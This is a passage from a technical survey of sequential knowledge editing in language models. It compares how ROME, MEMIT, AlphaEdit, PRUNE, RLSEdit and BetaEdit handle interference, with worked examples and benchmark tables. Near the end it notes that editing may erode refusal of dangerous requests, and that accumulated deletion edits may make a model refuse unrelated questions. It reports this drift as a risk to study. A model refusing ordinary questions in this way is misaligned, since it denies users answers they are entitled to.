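where k_C and k_F are the two keys and r is Firefox's residual when its turn comes. If k_F is (4, 3), the Chrome edit has already leaked (4.8, 0) to Firefox, so the residual is (−4.8, 5), and 96% of it reaches Chrome. Chrome ends up with a shift of (0.39, 4.8) instead of (5, 0).

| Key for "Firefox" | Overlap with Chrome's key | Chrome's shift after separate edits | Total change, separate edits | Total change, joint solution |
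|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, −3) | 0% | (5, 0) | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| (5, 0) | 60% | (3.2, 3) | 1.28 | 1.77 |
| (0, 5) | 80% | (1.8, 4) | 1.17 | 2.36 |
| (4, 3) | 96% | (0.39, 4.8) | 1.04 | 5.05 |

Solving for both edits together gives both keys exactly the right shift in every row, but requires a much larger weight change when the keys nearly coincide. Repeating the separate edits in turn would approach the joint solution slowly. At 96% overlap, each round removes about 8% of the remaining error.

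### How interference adds up

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, extend ROME's formula to a series of n edits. The output for any other key x is then off by

Σ rᵢ (kᵢ·C⁻¹x) / (kᵢ·C⁻¹kᵢ)

which is the sum of what each edit leaked to x. For a fact that was itself edited, only later edits count, so the oldest edits suffer most. The sum is certain to vanish only if the keys are perpendicular after the change of coordinates implicit in ROME's formula. Hu and colleagues call the overlap superposition, meaning that a network stores more items than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions.

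The keys of 128 CounterFact subjects overlapped in every layer of all 11 models tested, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-2-13B. The overlap was close to zero for most pairs of keys but far from zero for a minority. It was weaker in larger models within the same family, and stronger in later layers than in early ones.

The most striking pairs were in the first layer of GPT-J, where leakage was 100% between the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky, and between "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1". This may be because keys in the first layer depend heavily on the current token, and the names in each pair probably end in the same token. Editors normally work in later layers, where the rest of the name has more influence.

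Hu and colleagues conclude that superposition is the fundamental reason long series of edits fail, and that lossless editing is possible only without it. This is true of ROME's formula with a fixed C, but the Chrome and Firefox edits can both be exact at 96% overlap if they are solved for together. Hu and colleagues also expect interference to grow in proportion to the number of edits, which requires the leaked shifts to point the same way. If their directions are unrelated, 2,500 equal leaks add up to about 50 times one leak.

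### The condition number and PRUNE

A matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches vectors along a set of perpendicular directions, and its condition number is the largest singular value divided by the smallest. *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves an upper bound on how far an old key would have to move to keep producing its old value after an edit. This bound grows with the condition number.

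In Llama-2-7B, the condition number rose quickly as edits accumulated because the largest singular value grew while the smallest barely changed. For the sum of all ROME updates, the largest singular value rose from 7.25 after 10 edits to 57.61 after 200. For MEMIT, it rose from 7.46 to 23.39 after 100 edits and to 935 after 200. That last jump looks more like a breakdown than steady accumulation. One possible cause is that each value search starts from an already damaged model and needs a larger residual.

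Their remedy, PRUNE, leaves the original matrix W alone and shrinks the accumulated update. Any singular value s of the update that exceeds W's largest, s_max, becomes

s_max + log_α(s / s_max)

For example, if s_max is 10 and α is 2, a singular value of 935 shrinks to about 16.5. PRUNE needs to run only once, after the last edit.

After 100 MEMIT edits to Llama-2-7B, scores on arithmetic, summarisation, question answering and inference fell almost to zero without PRUNE but stayed close to the unedited model's with it. PRUNE also helped preserve earlier edits. After 200 ROME edits, the matrix's outputs for the first 100 keys were very different from the values ROME had written, and PRUNE brought most of them back. Even with PRUNE, efficacy was only 35.8% after 200 ROME edits to the definitions of concepts, compared with 10.1% without it.

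The condition number itself probably doesn't matter, because halving the smallest singular value would double it while hardly changing any output. A simpler argument for PRUNE is that the update can shift the output for an input by at most the update's largest singular value times the input's length. But this limit doesn't depend on which directions text uses, so PRUNE can shrink a harmless part of the update and leave a harmful one.

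### Keeping a summary of past keys

Recursive least squares prevents the interference instead of trimming it afterwards. The editor keeps a matrix S, which starts as λI, possibly plus a multiple of the key covariance, and adds k kᵀ to it after every edit. With M = S⁻¹ from before the edit, the update is

Δ = r (Mk)ᵀ / (1 + k·Mk)

This is the common formula for single edits with a ridge term of 1, except that M changes as edits accumulate. The editor doesn't need to invert S again each time, because the new M is

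M − (Mk)(Mk)ᵀ / (1 + k·Mk)

After the Chrome edit, with a very small λ, M gives almost no weight to the direction of Chrome's key, (3, 4). For Firefox's key, (4, 3), Mk points along (1.12, −0.84), the part of the key perpendicular to Chrome's. The Firefox edit therefore leaves Chrome's output practically unchanged, and the two edits add up to the joint solution.

The same holds for any number of edits. If the keys and target values stay fixed, the weights always equal the ridge solution for all the edits so far, so the order of the edits doesn't matter. Tapson and van Schaik's one-example-at-a-time training, described in the first section, uses the same algebra. The keys stay fixed if the editor changes only one layer. If it changes several, edits to the lower layers alter the keys that reach the higher ones, and the summary becomes slightly out of date.

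### Soft constraints over 10,000 edits

An editor called RLSEdit, from Wang and colleagues, applies this recursion to language models. Its starting S includes their two penalties, one for moving away from the original weights and one for disturbing preserved keys. Wang and colleagues argue that hard writes, as in ROME, force in each new fact and the interference accumulates. In their view, hard null-space preservation protects only the directions listed in advance, and protecting every past edit would require an ever longer list. RLSEdit instead balances new edits, past edits and the two penalties in one sum of squared errors.

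AlphaEdit already includes past keys as a soft term, so it is less rigid than this suggests. If its projector is replaced by the identity, its formula is exactly recursive least squares with S starting at I. Yang and colleagues found that the projector is close to the identity on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so the important difference is probably RLSEdit's soft penalty on preserved keys, which AlphaEdit omits because it relies on the projector.

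Wang and colleagues made 10,000 CounterFact edits, in batches of 100 except for ROME. Under CounterFact's two-answer scoring, a ruined model scores about 50.

| Model | Editor | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | ROME | 47.6 | 48.5 | 52.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | MEMIT | 49.7 | 49.2 | 51.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | AlphaEdit | 66.8 | 58.3 | 51.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | RLSEdit | 89.9 | 72.8 | 60.6 |
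| Qwen2.5-7B | AlphaEdit | 94.1 | 70.3 | 75.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLSEdit | 94.5 | 68.6 | 73.4 |

RLSEdit has a large advantage on Llama but none on Qwen. Old edits still became less effective over time. At the end of the Llama run, 71.2% of the first 500 edits worked, compared with 81.3% of the first 4,000.

On Llama, RLSEdit also preserved language understanding, general knowledge, mathematics and programming better than the other editors did. One programming task was to check whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a threshold. After 2,000 edits, the model edited with AlphaEdit wrote a correct program. After 4,000, its program also accepted numbers exactly the threshold distance apart, after 8,000 it compared numbers with themselves, and after 10,000 the output was garbled. The model edited with RLSEdit wrote a correct program every time.

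Suresh and Hariharan also applied 10,000 edits with AlphaEdit. Llama-3-8B's MMLU score fell from 0.61 to 0.52 after 5,000 edits and to 0.11 after 10,000. Efficacy dropped to about 49% at 5,000 edits on all four models they tested, and they suggest that the null space fills up around that point. But GPT-J's efficacy was back at 97.8% after 10,000 edits, and further edits wouldn't free up space in a full null space. The dip is more likely due to a fault in the 5,000-edit measurement.

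### One edit at a time

Editing in batches hides some of the difficulty, because each batch solves for 100 facts jointly. Liu, Liu and Li (2026) made every edit separately in *BetaEdit*. Their editor adds to AlphaEdit's formula a penalty for disturbing preserved keys, and recomputes the projector every 1,000 edits to cover past edits too. They tested it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with and without past keys, counting an edit as successful only if the new answer was the model's top choice.

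| Edits | Where the key comes from | Past keys included | Efficacy | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | Subject | No | 79.7 | 57.0 |
| 300 | Subject | Yes | 96.8 | 60.1 |
| 300 | Last token of the prompt | No | 26.3 | 46.7 |
| 300 | Last token of the prompt | Yes | 54.7 | 49.5 |
| 2,000 | Subject | No | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| 2,000 | Subject | Yes | 95.6 | 59.8 |
| 2,000 | Last token of the prompt | Yes | 0.0 | 10.0 |

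A model that answers every four-option question with the same letter gets an MMLU score of 10 on the paper's scale. Leaving out past keys reduced the edited model to that level, while including them kept it working. Results on Qwen3-4B and GPT-J were similar.

It is less obvious why protecting past edits should also protect general knowledge. Liu and colleagues prove that it keeps the total weight change smaller if no two updates oppose each other. The Chrome and Firefox edits violate that condition, and for them the joint solution changes the weights more. On Llama, however, including past keys did slow the growth of the total change. Using the keys of random subjects instead also slowed it somewhat, but editing performance suffered. Part of the benefit may therefore come from protecting what all subject names have in common.

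After 10,000 separate edits to Llama, BetaEdit had 73.2% efficacy and an MMLU score of 57.4. AlphaEdit and MEMIT both had zero efficacy, even with past keys included. At 5,000 edits, MEMIT still had 87.1% efficacy, while AlphaEdit had already collapsed. This difference supports Wang and colleagues' preference for soft preservation.

The remedy fails when keys are nearly identical, such as when every prompt ends in "is". If n edits shared exactly the same key and λ were tiny, the recursive formula would give the nth edit only 1/n of its shift, because it weights all n values equally. The same would happen if a user corrected Chrome's developer and then its release date, since both facts have their key at "Chrome".

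Requests of different kinds can conflict too. In *MuEdit*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) edited Llama-3-8B for five tasks in turn, including factual questions and sentiment classification. They measured the conflict between two tasks by how much the space free for editing shrinks when an edit must preserve both. Ordering the tasks so that consecutive ones conflicted little raised AlphaEdit's generalisation on zsRE from 0.24 to 0.51. Their own editor restricts each update to directions that two selected earlier tasks leave free, and uses a pseudoinverse because the restricted matrix has no ordinary inverse. It scored 0.85 with the best order and 0.84 when the tasks were not known in advance.

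### Do harmless edits weaken safety?

The 2026 evidence on this is thin. Suresh and Hariharan used AlphaEdit to make ordinary CounterFact edits, then tested the edited models on XSTest, which mixes dangerous requests that a model should refuse with harmless ones that only sound dangerous. Llama-3-8B scored 0.84 before editing, between 0.70 and 0.84 during the first 5,000 edits, and 0.33 after 6,000.

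A model that treats every prompt alike scores 0.33 on an evenly split test, so this result doesn't show whether the edited model answered dangerous requests or refused harmless ones. General ability broke down at the same point, with the score on BoolQ, a reading test of yes-or-no questions, falling from 0.61 to 0.15. Until then, refusal had held up at least as well as general knowledge. The experiment shows that thousands of harmless edits can destroy a model's ability to tell dangerous requests from harmless ones, but it doesn't suggest that safety fails first.

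### What a system needs to remember

Sequential edits can damage a model long before the 5,000th edit. *Beyond Memorization* (2025), a test of medical knowledge editing, reports that after 50 edits with either ROME or MEMIT, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored almost zero on general questions and arithmetic. With AlphaEdit, the model still solved 62.2% of the arithmetic problems after 100 edits.

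Such a system has to store some information between requests. For the down-projection of Llama-3-8B, S has about 205 million entries, however many edits it covers. The keys, target values and original weights' outputs for a few hundred edits take up far less space, and computing the ridge solution for t edits from them requires inverting only a t × t matrix. Storing the edits as a list also lets a user withdraw or replace a request, which avoids the problem of repeated edits to one subject.

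For deletion requests, the record is a privacy problem because each key comes from the content the user wants deleted. The summary S isn't anonymous either. After a single request, subtracting its starting value leaves k kᵀ, which reveals the key up to its sign.

Interference also takes a different form when every request has the same target, such as STAMP's average refusal. A later deletion is then unlikely to undo an earlier one, since both push towards refusal. But the edits also shift unrelated prompts in similar directions. These shifts can add up in proportion to the number of requests, so the model may gradually start refusing questions that no request covered.
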